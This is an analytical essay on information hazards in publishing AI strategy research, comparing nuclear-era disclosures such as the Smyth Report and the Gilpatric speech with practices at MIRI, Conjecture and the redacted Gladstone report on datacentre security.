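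General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, commissioned the report and ordered rules about what it could contain. According to FAS's *Security Classification of Information*, Smyth and Richard Tolman, Groves's adviser, wrote the rules, and James Conant, a senior science official, approved them. In an account published by the IAEA, Smyth recalled that President Truman made the final decision on the advice of Groves, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and others.

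Officials had several reasons to publish the Smyth Report. Smyth wrote in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* that citizens are responsible for national policy and can decide wisely only if they are informed, so he addressed the scientists and engineers who could explain the bomb to everyone else. Groves was concerned about security because thousands of scientists would soon leave the project and talk. Publishing some facts would let the government define clearly what they could disclose and prosecute anyone who disclosed more. OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports* similarly explains that officials expected a selective release to make the remaining secrets easier to keep. A diary entry reproduced by JF Ptak Science Books (2008), apparently Stimson's, calls a carefully prepared statement "the lesser evil".

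Groves worried more about revealing technical details than about revealing which methods had worked, since he expected newspapers to report the successful methods anyway. In Bostrom's terms, he guarded against the data hazard and accepted a template hazard. Critics at the time thought he had this backwards. Once a country knows which methods lead to a bomb, it can work out the details itself, but if it has only the details, it may spend years on the wrong method.

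Historians disagree about how much the report helped the Soviet Union. The New York Review of Books lists it among the sources that helped Soviet scientists choose between methods. Ord thinks it was of relatively little use because spies had already given Soviet scientists much of its content, though it helped confirm intelligence they did not fully trust. Holloway's account partly supports Ord, because the Soviet project, like the American one, pursued every route to a bomb and so did not rely on the report to choose one.

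The report may have been more useful to the rest of the Soviet project than to its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov. He had seen the stolen documents but could not tell most of his colleagues where his ideas came from. The report was a published American book, so it could be shared openly. The Soviet government translated it and distributed it so widely that Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn read it in a labour camp and later lectured on it to fellow prisoners.

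The best-known specific leak involved a sentence that officials tried to withdraw. The first edition of the Smyth Report mentioned that an unforeseen "poisoning" effect, in which fission products absorb neutrons, had nearly stopped the American plutonium reactors. Officials removed the sentence from the next edition, but it appeared in the Russian translation, which otherwise followed the later version. Ord concludes that Soviet readers compared the two editions and that the deletion alerted them to the problem. The translators may instead have copied the sentence from the British edition, which apparently kept it. The translation doesn't show whether the information helped anyone run a reactor.

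The best alternative explanation for the speed of the Soviet project is espionage, along with capable physicists and an enormous workforce. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb by June 1945, two months before the Smyth Report appeared. Kovalchuk and colleagues estimate that intelligence of all kinds saved about a year. Kurchatov thought 100 tons of uranium oxide found in Germany had saved a year in building the first reactor. Any separate effect of the Smyth Report was probably small by comparison.

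Another disclosure might have mattered more, but Truman chose not to make it. A committee had advised him to tell Stalin about the bomb and raise the question of how to handle it after the war, but at Potsdam in July 1945 he mentioned only a weapon of unusual destructive force. Stalin already knew about the project from his spies. Holloway thinks a franker statement would not have stopped Stalin from wanting a bomb, but might have reduced the distrust that followed. Telling a rival what he already knows can make a confrontation harder to avoid, as Bostrom's recognition hazard suggests, but in this case it might have made the confrontation less bitter.

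### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Nikita Khrushchev then exaggerated what his country could do. In November 1959 he said that a single factory had produced 250 rockets with hydrogen warheads in a year. American intelligence had already judged in 1958 that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made the supposed "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

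President Eisenhower doubted that the missile gap existed, partly because photographs taken by American U-2 spy planes since 1956 had shown no large Soviet missile force. He would not publish the photographs, in part because they would have shown Moscow what the cameras could see, which was an enemy hazard. Publication also posed a recognition hazard. Soviet radar had tracked the flights from the start, but Khrushchev did not want to admit publicly that he could not shoot the planes down. After Soviet forces shot one down in May 1960, both governments had to take a public position, and a summit in Paris collapsed.

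Satellite photographs settled the question over the following year. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on American nuclear war plans, wrote in his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that in autumn 1961 the United States had about 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The National Intelligence Estimate of September 1961, now declassified, gives a range of 10 to 25 Soviet launchers. Historians now accept a figure close to four, but the United States was ahead by either count.

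Emery-Xu and colleagues use the episode to illustrate their race model, but it fits less easily into Bostrom's catalogue. Khrushchev's boasts were false, so they were not information hazards in his sense. The harm came from withholding true information, namely the American evidence against those boasts. Voters and most members of Congress heard Khrushchev's claims without seeing the photographs that cast doubt on them. When Eisenhower said in January 1961 that the missile gap showed every sign of being a fiction, he still could not show them the evidence.

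Secrecy explains only part of the mistake. The U-2 had covered only part of the Soviet Union, and analysts who had seen every photograph still disagreed. As late as June 1961, the official estimate was 50 to 100 launchers. Publishing the evidence in 1959 would have made the public more doubtful about the gap but would not have disproved it.

The best rival explanation for the American build-up is domestic politics. Kennedy accelerated the Polaris and Minuteman missile programmes in early 1961, when estimates of Soviet missile numbers were still too high. The overestimate helped start the expansion and gave its supporters a good argument, but it cannot explain why the build-up continued after the estimates fell. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), Desmond Ball attributed the size of the force largely to campaign commitments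 and to bargaining with the air force and Congress.

### The Gilpatric speech

The Kennedy administration now had to decide whether to reveal that the United States was ahead. Khrushchev had been threatening Western access to Berlin, and his threats were more frightening if people believed his claims about missiles. On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, told a meeting of business leaders that the United States had hundreds of long-range bombers, 96 missiles on submarines and dozens of intercontinental missiles. He said that after a surprise attack the United States could strike back with a force "at least as extensive as what the Soviets can deliver by striking first".

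Khrushchev already knew how few missiles he had before Gilpatric's speech. Roger Hilsman, then the State Department's intelligence chief, argued in *To Move a Nation* (1967) that learning the Americans also knew would have frightened the Soviet leaders. Newspapers had reported lower estimates of Soviet missile numbers in September, but an official speech made American superiority common knowledge among the superpowers and their allies. The speech was therefore a recognition hazard. It was also a commitment hazard for Khrushchev because, as Washington intended, he could no longer use imaginary missiles to make his threats believable.

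Seven months later Khrushchev decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. The Soviet Union had plenty of medium-range missiles, which could reach the United States from Cuba but not from Soviet territory, so this was a quick way to reduce the imbalance. Hilsman thought the exposure of Soviet weakness had led to the decision. If he was right, the disclosure helped cause the Cuban missile crisis, which was more dangerous than the crisis it was meant to make safer.

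The best rival explanation is that Khrushchev wanted to protect Cuba, which he gave as his main reason. The United States had sponsored the failed Bay of Pigs invasion in April 1961 and was running a covert campaign against Fidel Castro's government. Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who used Soviet archives for *"One Hell of a Gamble"* (1997), emphasise both his fear of losing Cuba and his concern about the balance of power. Khrushchev also resented the American missiles in Turkey.

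Even if Khrushchev's main motive was the balance of power, the speech may have mattered less than the weapons it described. The United States would have kept building missiles whether or not Gilpatric mentioned them, and Khrushchev would still have wanted to catch up. The speech could have added urgency by exposing his bluff and embarrassing him in front of his allies. A Soviet record from spring 1962 connecting the speech to the decision would be much better evidence than the order of events.

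Two of Khrushchev's decisions that people might attribute to the speech came before it. On 17 October, four days before Gilpatric spoke, Khrushchev withdrew his deadline for a Berlin settlement and announced the test of a 50-megaton bomb, which took place at the end of the month. The speech may still have discouraged him from renewing the deadline.

Kennedy could have sent Khrushchev the same figures privately. That might have ended the bluff with less humiliation, but it would not have reassured West Berliners or America's allies, who had heard the boasts too.

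### How AI differs

Ord warns against using the history of the bomb as a guide to AI. The bomb was a weapon, and governments developed it during a total war. He thinks AI may involve more companies, and even open academic research, in place of competing national programmes. This makes Breit's and Groves's methods harder to copy. Breit could rely on a few journal editors and on physicists who feared the same enemy, and Groves could threaten scientists with prosecution. AI companies compete for customers and investors, as Joliot-Curie competed for credit and funding, and no single official decides what they all release.

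Leaks and public products also weaken the comparison with nuclear weapons. The Asia Society expects that competitors may be able to copy advanced AI as it develops. A company that sells access to a new model shows its rivals that such a model is possible, whereas the United States kept it secret until Hiroshima that an atomic bomb could be built. Strategy papers can still reveal plans and weaknesses that products do not, but they are unlikely to be the first sign that a major AI project exists.

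## Why argue about strategy in the open?

Physicists' silence about fission probably delayed Germany very little, and it led Flyorov to guess that the United States had a secret project. But even if secrecy achieves little, publishing still needs its own justification, since a paper that does no harm may also do no good. People who want AI strategy debated openly also make positive arguments for it, and each faces a serious objection.

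### Outsiders find mistakes

A strategy paper can fail because of one wrong assumption about chips, Chinese politics or nuclear deterrence, and few authors know all three subjects well. If each informed reader has a 10 per cent chance of noticing the mistake, five readers of a private draft will catch it 41 per cent of the time, and fifty readers of the published paper more than 99 per cent of the time. The real advantage is smaller because readers influence one another, though colleagues in a small circle probably do so even more. Within two months of the MAIM paper's publication, critics at RAND and elsewhere had challenged its assumptions about targets and retaliation.

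The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz (1989), in *The Weapon of Openness*, explained why closed groups hold on to their mistakes. He distinguished ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, from "cherished" errors, which powerful people want to keep for reasons of prestige, politics or money. In open science, opponents attack cherished errors at meetings and in journals, but in a secret project the dispute becomes a political battle that whoever has more influence wins. Secrecy also makes it hard for someone with a new idea to win support outside the hierarchy, which is usually where they have to win it first.

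*Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (Beren, 2023) describes a simpler problem in AI safety research. Beren's colleagues often spoke of ideas they considered too dangerous to share. When Beren eventually heard them, many had been in the published literature for years, with mixed results. The colleagues hadn't checked, because someone who never plans to use an idea has little reason to spend days finding out whether it is new.

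Gregory Lewis, lead author of *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, thinks an author can get most of these benefits privately. In a forum reply excerpted in Nonlinear's *We summarized the top info hazard articles*, he argues that telling everyone adds little beyond telling the people who matter. In biology those people are few and easy to identify. Beren doubts that sharing only with a trusted circle would work for AI, because its members would soon have too much to review and most good ideas will come from people outside it. Einstein, a patent clerk, could not have contributed to physics if a few elite professors had kept the subject to themselves.

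Private review works best when the author knows who could prove her wrong. She probably knows who could check an estimate of chip stocks, but the best critic of a claim about how Chinese leaders would interpret an American threat may be someone she has never heard of. Friends who review a draft are also lenient. One participant in the exchange that Lewis joined recalled that friends had judged a text harmless, but strangers who read it later thought it was harmful.

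### Rivals need to know what the other knows

Two governments can each conclude that a race is too dangerous and still race, because neither knows that the other agrees. In the trust dilemma described earlier, a country holds back only if it thinks its rival is more than 80 per cent likely to do the same. Suppose an analyst privately convinces both governments that a race is too dangerous. If each still thinks the other is only 70 per cent likely to hold back, both will race. If she publishes her argument instead, and each government sees the other's experts accept it, their estimates may rise to 90 per cent, and both will hold back even though neither has learned anything more about AI.

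Publishing warnings about AI can also prompt some readers to build it. Tamsin Leake, who writes about AI alignment, tentatively thinks that people who decide to build AI after hearing that it is powerful do more damage than people who become afraid can prevent. A single sufficiently capable builder is enough to cause that damage, so the arithmetic that favours public review works against openness here. If ten organisations read a warning and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of starting a project in response, the chance that at least one will is about 65 per cent.

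The history of AI safety offers some support for this. A participant in the discussion *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* sees a strong case that Eliezer Yudkowsky's early talks and introductions brought powerful AI closer. The same writer doubts that MIRI's plan to build a safe AI had much effect, since Demis Hassabis probably didn't found DeepMind to beat an organisation he expected to fail. If the writer is right, talking about AI did more to start the race than MIRI's plan to build it.

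Leake's argument was stronger when few people knew that AI was powerful. Silence can't restore that situation now that the White House has put winning the race in the title of its AI plan. The argument is still a good reason for caution about ideas that have not yet spread. Governments can create common knowledge without publishing anything by sending their experts to the same closed meeting, but that doesn't help the companies, legislators and smaller countries that do not attend.

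### Will capable states work it out anyway?

After the Second World War, former Manhattan Project scientists who founded what became the Federation of American Scientists argued that there was "no secret to be kept". swansont recounts in *Is Secrecy Worth It?* that they thought Soviet scientists were just as able to discover the facts of physics, so secrecy could at best slow them slightly.

Ideas about strategy should be easier to rediscover than bomb physics, since nobody needs a laboratory to think of them. A large intelligence service can assign people to ask how its country might pool its chips or disable a rival's data centre. A small country that hosts data centres may have nobody working on such questions, and ordinary voters certainly have no analysts of their own. If authors keep quiet, powerful states may lose little, while the people who could suffer from a clash between them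 stay uninformed.

Alexey Turchin, who writes about catastrophic risks, turned this into a general argument for openness. People trying to prevent catastrophes need a full list of the dangers, while someone who wants to cause one needs technical knowledge of only one method. He therefore wanted to discuss strategy publicly and keep dangerous technical details private. In Nonlinear's summary of his case, a layman using Wikipedia is unlikely to think of anything powerful that a hostile secret service could not. If an outsider came up with an idea in a day, specialists probably know it already, and someone less interested in prevention may soon publish it anyway. Turchin also thought so much dangerous information was already public that it would be difficult to make matters worse.

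Lewis, replying to Turchin, disagreed with most of this. His rule of thumb was to avoid looking for or publishing ideas that are both novel and potentially dangerous. He measured novelty by what a relatively uninformed bad actor would know, so he did not think a dangerous point was safe to highlight just because an expert could find it in a journal. He rejected the claim that things could hardly get worse. He also saw no clear line between technical details and general ideas, because realizing that something is possible in principle may be harder than all the steps that follow.

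Turchin proposed judging a public statement by how much it raises humanity's chance of survival through better preparation, minus how much it raises the risk by informing bad actors. Suppose publishing a paper would gain 0.30 percentage points from preparation and lose 0.10 from informing bad actors. The net gain is 0.20, so by Turchin's formula publication does more good than harm. But if sending the paper only to a few key people would gain 0.25 and lose 0.01, the net gain would be 0.24. Lewis argues that an author should compare publication with other ways of sharing the work, as well as with silence.

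His standard of novelty fits terrorism better than it fits a race between states. Rival governments employ experts, and if authors withheld everything that would be new to an uninformed reader, they could publish almost nothing about strategy. But Turchin's division between strategy and technique gives strategy authors less protection than it seems to. "Pool your chips for one training run" contains no technical detail, but it may be all that a minister needs to hear. Bostrom wrote that one "likes to believe" that studying such risks reduces them on balance, but nobody knows whether it does.

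### Who benefits from secrecy?

Kantrowitz's essay is best known for attacking people who keep secrets. In the passage Bostrom quotes, Kantrowitz writes that access to deeper secrets brings higher status, that people who get ahead in such a culture learn to use secrecy for their own advancement, and that they unsurprisingly see publication as a danger to national security. He read a prohibition in President Reagan's 1982 executive order as a short summary of how secrecy corrupts. The order forbade officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or mistakes, or to prevent embarrassment.

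He thought some secrets, such as the positions of submarines, were perfectly justified. He also accepted that a new wartime organisation could use secrecy well for a time, because its members would still behave as they had in the open. But he thought abuse would then spread as people saw that it worked and went unpunished. He concluded that in a long peacetime rivalry, an open country gains more from its openness than its adversaries gain from reading its research. He expected openness to matter even more in future, and named AI as one of three technologies whose military uses might match those of nuclear weapons.

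Kantrowitz proposed, using cryptography as his model, that governments fund open research with no connection to their secret programmes. Admiral Bobby Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency, had objected that a few mathematicians with no access to secrets might show other countries that their codes were insecure. Kantrowitz replied that if such a small group could find what those countries' secret services had missed, it might also find what America's had missed. For missile defence, he would have kept the design of each decoy secret but opened the basic research on telling decoys from warheads.

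Independent writing on AI strategy resembles one of these programmes. Analysts without security clearances can't leak classified plans, but they can point out a weakness that officials have overlooked or would rather not admit. However, this argument conflicts with the claim that capable states will work out the main ideas themselves. If independent analysts find things that secret agencies miss, a rival's agency can learn from them too. An author therefore can't easily claim both that her government badly needs to hear an idea and that the idea is too obvious to help an equally capable rival.

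*Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness*, a sympathetic assessment by a writer named Will, notes that Kantrowitz gave few examples and even fewer sources. It also notes that private companies develop products in secret without the failures Kantrowitz's theory predicts. Florian Dorner, who commented on the essay for Nonlinear, suggests that profits keep companies in check, while success is harder to measure in government.

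Lewis was unpersuaded by Kantrowitz. He pointed out that the NSA, military research agencies and defence contractors had worked in secret for decades and did not seem dramatically worse in the 1980s than in the 1950s. The NSA probably discovered differential cryptanalysis, a technique for breaking ciphers, years before academics published it. Lewis also said that early nuclear secrecy helped give the Manhattan Project a decisive lead, though the evidence from Germany weakens that example.

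Will and Lewis agreed that secrecy does some harm and came to see the main question as whether that harm grows over time. Suppose secrecy brings a country 10 units of benefit a year and at first does 4 units of harm a year. If the yearly harm rises by 0.5 units each year, secrecy becomes a net loss after 12 years, and after 24 years the losses have cancelled the earlier gains. If the harm stays at 4 units a year, secrecy remains a net benefit for as long as the country keeps it up. Nobody has measured the trend, and Lewis reasonably thinks that people who claim the harm grows should have to show it.

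Kantrowitz's more modest claim, which doesn't depend on the trend, is that people who hold a secret and also decide whether to keep it have a selfish reason to keep it. Beren sees this in AI safety organisations, where leaders can defend a decision by citing reasons too hazardous to reveal, which nobody can then question.

### Public consent

A government that races to build superintelligence takes risks on behalf of people who can't opt out. Arvin Quist, a classification specialist at Oak Ridge, writes in *Security Classification of Information* that when officials keep the grounds for a decision secret, citizens and Congress have to accept the judgment of an insider whose excuse is that they would agree if they knew what he knows. The Atomic Energy Commission probably lost much of the public's trust because it kept unnecessary secrets about radioactive fallout from nuclear tests in the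 1950s and 1960s.

Kantrowitz saw something similar in the debate over Reagan's missile defence programme. Because the possible countermeasures were secret, the public could only watch rival authorities disagree about evidence it was not allowed to see. American voters had faced the same problem with the missile gap in 1960.

But voters don't need every fact to consent to a policy. They can decide whether their government should threaten to sabotage a rival's AI without knowing which cooling system a saboteur would choose. The argument from consent therefore supports publishing analyses of the stakes much more strongly than publishing lists of targets. Unfortunately, the information citizens most need may also be the most likely to alarm a rival. The claim that the winner will dominate everyone else, for example, may do more to intensify a race than any list of targets.

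Consent is also one-sided, because a debate in American newspapers informs both American voters and Chinese officials, while Chinese citizens have much less chance to question their own government's plans. Kantrowitz thought openness would strengthen the United States even if the Soviet Union did nothing in return, because it would reduce corruption and division at home. Someone who rejects that view can still think democratic control is worth some loss of advantage, but should admit that it may bring one.

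### Does the concept flatter authors?

All these arguments take the hazard seriously but weigh it against other considerations. Beren's critique is more basic, because it questions why people call their own ideas hazardous. Anyone who does so implies that they have a powerful idea and are responsible enough to withhold it. Nobody else can test the idea while it stays secret, so its author can exaggerate without being found out. Beren compares this to a party where socialist intellectuals all say they have billion-dollar business ideas but are too principled to use them. Some may be right, but a guest would be wise to doubt most of them.

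Beren also thinks the concept encourages a "great man" view of science, in which one person can change the course of a field by sharing or withholding a discovery. In practice, progress usually comes from many people building on one another's work. Andy Jones's experience fits this critique, since the rush of huge projects he warned of in his overhang post did not come when he expected it.

The critique rests mainly on Beren's personal experience, which is probably a biased sample. People are more willing to reveal an idea they have stopped worrying about, so the ideas Beren eventually heard may have been the weakest. Two other sources give the critique a little support. Nonlinear mentions a survey of effective altruists in which a few respondents said that certain groups were far more cautious than experts thought necessary. *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack* reports that even senior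 biosecurity professionals disagree about what counts as hazardous, which makes it hard for newcomers to learn the standard.

Beren accepts that real hazards exist and would not share a technique that made AI training 100 times faster. But Beren wants people to call an idea hazardous only if there is strong evidence that it substantially advances AI, works on real systems at scale, is not already reasonably well known and has no bearing on safety. Hardly any strategy paper could meet that test, because nearly all of them have some bearing on safety and nobody can run a trial to find out whether a government would pool its chips after reading an essay. The test is useful for engineering tricks, but strategy authors who adopted it would almost never withhold anything.

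If others will soon publish the same idea, one author's choice to publish or stay silent changes little. The critique therefore weakens some of the case for openness as well as the case for secrecy. An author who thinks her silence can't protect anyone should also doubt that voters or diplomats need her paper to learn the idea. Publishing still has one benefit for her, since critics can correct her mistakes only if she shows them her work.

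### What attackers and defenders would have known

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a more systematic way to compare harms and benefits. They ask whether publishing a piece of research does more to help people misuse a technology or to help others prevent the misuse. They wrote after OpenAI delayed the release of its GPT-2 language model in 2019, when researchers on both sides of the debate over the delay were borrowing arguments from computer security.

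How much attackers gain from published research depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or hearing it from other attackers. It also depends on whether they will read the research, understand it and have the other resources they need. Publication therefore gives the most help to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Who these people are depends on the kind of information. A deep insight helps highly skilled groups that came close to discovering it, while ready-made code helps people with few skills.

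The same questions apply to defenders, along with some others. Would a warning tell them about a danger they hadn't noticed? How many more people would then look for a solution? Does an effective solution exist, and how hard would it be to get everyone to adopt it?

Whether disclosure helps defenders differs greatly between fields. When someone finds a flaw in a program, the maker can often write a fix within weeks and send it to users automatically, so disclosure usually helps defenders once the maker has had time to prepare. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have been expensive, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Disclosure is even more harmful in nuclear research. Publishing uranium enrichment methods in the 1960s would have made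 India and Pakistan better able to destroy each other's cities without helping either country shelter its people.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively place much AI research closer to locks than to software, because the weaknesses it exposes are hard to patch. For example, criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and no patch can change the fact that people recognise one another by voice. The paper concludes that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

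Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the common excuse that publication does no harm because another group will soon publish the same result. They think researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This partly answers Beren, since a shared norm can achieve a good deal even if one author's silence achieves nothing.

### Where a race strains the framework

Shevlane and Dafoe limit their framework to direct, intentional misuse. They leave out military instability, which is the main worry about strategy papers, and benefits such as civilian control of science, which are much of the case for open debate. Their questions are still useful to a strategy author. A paper showing that a country could pool its scattered chips would most help a state that has the chips but has not thought of pooling them. The leading state probably knows this already, and a state without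 chips can't use the idea.

The framework is harder to apply to a race because each state is both attacker and defender, whereas in the telephone fraud the criminals attacked and the company defended. A government that reads about the chips can prepare for its rival to pool them, but it can also pool its own. If the knowledge increases each state's ability to threaten more than its ability to protect itself, publishing it leaves both less safe, even if neither wants a war.

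This also makes Lewis's advice to share information in the way that most favours good actors over bad ones hard to apply. The advice is sensible when the bad actors are terrorists, but in a race each government thinks it is the good actor, and an analyst who privately briefs only her own government may be helping it to attack. Shevlane and Dafoe's appendix on accidents fits better here, because it considers people who use a technology carelessly or put other goals before safety, instead of attackers. A government that hurries because of a strategy paper may be doing the same.

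An AI race is also harder to fix than a software flaw. A researcher who finds a software flaw can warn the maker, wait for the fix and then publish. The fix for a race may be a treaty, which no single party can write alone. Both governments have to understand the problem before they can negotiate, so the author can't keep it secret from the rival until the fix is ready.

Suppose a rival would discover a dangerous method on its own in two years and need another six months to use it. Suppose also that a treaty takes four years to negotiate once both governments recognise the problem. If nobody publishes, they recognise it only when the rival finds the method.

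| What the author does | Rival can act from | Treaty takes effect | Years of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes the problem and the method | Year 0.5 | Year 4 | 3.5 |
| Stays silent | Year 2.5 | Year 6 | 3.5 |
| Publishes the problem only | Year 2.5 | Year 4 | 1.5 |
| Publishes the problem only, but this halves the rival's search | Year 1.5 | Year 4 | 2.5 |

In this example, silence postpones the dangerous period by two years without shortening it. Publishing the problem without the method shortens it, even if the warning helps the rival somewhat. But if the warning gives the whole method away, as it might when most of the danger lies in the general idea, the result is the same as publishing everything. The comparison also assumes that negotiations succeed. If they fail, silence still delays the danger by two years compared with full publication, while describing only the problem delays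 it by at most two years and perhaps by only one.

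## How have strategy authors withheld, softened or staged their work?

In that example, publishing the problem without the method did better than silence or full disclosure. Real authors have more options. The most severe is never to write the paper. Milder ones are sharing it only with a small group, leaving out operational detail, redacting passages, writing different versions for different readers, delaying publication, and publishing in a less prominent venue. People who work on AI have done all of these, but few of the documented cases involve a strategy author who held something back because it was dangerous.

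### A story that stopped in 2026

In August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the team behind *AI 2027*, published *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), a year-by-year scenario about AI. He thought most authors choose an ending and arrange the story to reach it, so he started from the present and kept asking what would plausibly happen next. He had meant to continue to AGI and beyond, but he "chickened out", as he put it in his introduction to *AI 2027* (reposted on the EA Forum by a user called Manuel), and the published scenario stops at 2026.

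The phrase doesn't make his motive clear. He may have feared ridicule, being wrong in public, or what readers would do with the rest of the story. Only the last would be a worry about information hazards.

Kokotajlo later described *AI 2027* as more or less keeping a promise to finish the story, so readers waited three years and eight months for an ending. It was probably different from the ending he would have written in 2021, because he had since worked at OpenAI, assembled a team and seen the results of war games. The team finished a draft in December 2024, then delayed publication for several months to improve the scenario in response to feedback.

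The drawback of stopping early became visible only when Collier (2026) went through the old forecasts with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had foreseen the move from chatbots to AI agents and a fight over chip sales to China, though he expected the fight in 2024 and it came in 2022. He had also expected new chip factories to open faster than they did, and far more AI propaganda than Collier could find. She told him his record was good enough to make her nervous about *AI 2027*, parts of which she finds implausible.

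Nobody can check the unpublished part in this way. If Kokotajlo had published his 2021 expectations for 2027 and later, an official deciding how far to trust *AI 2027* could compare the two to see how stable his views had been. Instead, the official has to judge Kokotajlo's forecasts about superintelligence by his forecasts about chatbots. Kokotajlo warns against relying on the chatbot forecasts too heavily, since *AI 2027* involves more technological transitions and is probably harder to get right.

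### Secrecy as the default

MIRI went much further, but with technical research. In its *2018 Update* (2018), director Nate Soares announced that most of its results would stay inside the institute unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. The default matters because busy people often put off such decisions, and a result that would be published by default at most institutes would stay secret at MIRI.

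MIRI was trying to work out what it would mean to aim a powerful AI at a chosen task, and Soares could not tell whether success would also help people build more powerful AI. He explained why by comparing two branches of mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks rounding errors by carrying an upper and a lower bound through a calculation, which makes the answer more trustworthy but does not speed up the computer. If MIRI's insights were like that, Soares thought it should spread them as widely as possible. Probability theory alone can't classify cat pictures, but it was central to how researchers discovered methods that can. An insight like that might speed up AI years later, and Soares saw no reliable way to tell the two kinds apart in advance. He concluded that MIRI should be cautious about releasing results and might have to delay some for a very long time.

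Soares had other reasons besides hazard for MIRI's policy of keeping research private by default. Some MIRI researchers had begun to avoid thinking about safety ideas that might turn out to be dangerous. Researchers reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. The policy let them develop an idea and discuss it with colleagues before considering whether to publish it. Soares also thought that half-finished ideas were of little use to outsiders and that explaining them took time away from research.

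A strategy author could likewise write a candid draft and decide later what to do with it. This is somewhat riskier than in mathematics, because a stolen draft about a rival's weak point may be usable as it stands, while a half-finished mathematical idea means little to anyone who steals it.

Soares expected the policy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit researchers and raise money, to reduce the outside criticism it received, and to limit its help to others working on the same problems. He also expected secrecy to take up staff time. The longer MIRI waited to release a result, the less time others would have to build on it and the more likely someone would waste effort rediscovering it. The following May, MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) confirmed that the policy covered its research overall.

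The AI safety company Conjecture published its *Internal Infohazard Policy* in 2022. This too was mainly about technical research. The company worried about information that could bring AGI sooner, and complained that people had written a great deal about such hazards but had rarely turned it into a policy anyone could follow. It took advice from outsiders, including Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo, and posted the policy on LessWrong, where other organisations could copy it.

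One reader there found that Conjecture's policy mostly described a process. It listed five kinds of information that staff should presume hazardous, but otherwise left the decision to project leaders and a coordinator. An outsider could therefore learn who decides but very little about how they decide. That may be unavoidable, since detailed examples of dangerous ideas would be dangerous themselves, but it makes the judgement hard for others to copy or criticise.

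### One version for the White House, another for the public

In writing about the AI race, the best-documented case of withholding information for fear of harm is *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report on how the United States could protect a national superintelligence project from theft and sabotage. Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI and security, spent a year on the research and interviewed more than 100 specialists. They also toured a data centre with former special forces soldiers, who quickly noticed cheap ways to disable it. Sources asked the Harrises not to reveal the components or techniques involved.

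The brothers withheld this material in several ways. They replaced some passages with rows of asterisks. According to a note on the cover, the length of each gap is random, so that nobody can test a guess by counting letters. In some quotations they replaced the name of a part with a vague phrase in brackets. Elsewhere they wrote that they could not go into details, and in two places they offered to tell readers more on request.

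The brothers also staged the release. They said the complete version had circulated inside the White House in the weeks before the public got the redacted one, according to Perrigo's *TIME* article *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. Officials could therefore start work before hostile readers knew the report existed. The redactions have no end date, and data-centre operators who want the missing advice have to ask for it.

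The redactions mainly remove data hazards. Readers of the public version still learn that cheap attacks exist, roughly what they would cost and how long repairs would take. This is an idea hazard for anyone who had not thought of such attacks. The brothers presumably accepted that risk because an operator who has never heard of a problem won't pay to fix it.

A visible gap also draws attention, as the missing physics papers did for Flyorov. Cutting the passages without marking them would have revealed less about which sections mattered most. But the asterisks let an honest reader see that there is more to ask for and that the authors have not run out of evidence.

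The redactions do much less to reduce the danger that strategy writing will intensify a race. The brothers argue openly that superintelligence could give the United States a decisive and perhaps permanent advantage. They also write that a national project should be part of "an offensive counterintelligence motion that disrupts similar projects by adversaries". They blacked out some of the related detail, but a Chinese official who knows where the report circulated could still take that sentence as a sign of what Washington is considering. An author can remove a component's name without weakening her argument, but if the argument itself is the hazard, she would have to remove some of the argument too.

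Some of the gaps seem unrelated to attacks. A former executive of the Pentagon's innovation unit told the brothers that if legislators knew how compromised one AI laboratory might be, "there would be a significant appetite to shut this all down". The public version does not name the laboratory, perhaps to protect a source or avoid a lawsuit, but the omission also shields the company from legislators who might have acted.

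A government can also put the sensitive part in a classified document and publish the rest, as *AI Security Priorities* recommends. Independent authors can't classify anything, so their closest option is to give officials the full text, as the Harris brothers did.

### Longer versions and quieter places

A paper can have two versions without hiding anything. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang issued *Superintelligence Strategy* in a standard and an expert version, and both are public. The Center for AI Safety announced them in the same newsletter, describing the expert version as "in-depth", and the standard version refers readers to it for more detail. Publishing both kept nothing from a foreign intelligence service. If anything, it gives specialists in every country the fuller text and busy officials the shorter one.

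A short version of a paper can change what the public takes from its argument, because authors usually cut conditions and objections first. This matters for claims about decisive advantage or sabotage, where a qualification in the long version may separate a warning from a recommendation. Authors who want to soften a paper would do better to keep the qualifications in the version most people will read.

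Ajeya Cotra tried to limit how people shared her *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra 2020) without limiting who could read it. The report estimated when AI might transform the economy, and Cotra worked for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. In September 2020 she put the report in an open online folder and told readers of LessWrong where to find it. She asked them not to spread it widely in a "low-bandwidth way", for example by posting its main charts on Facebook or Twitter.

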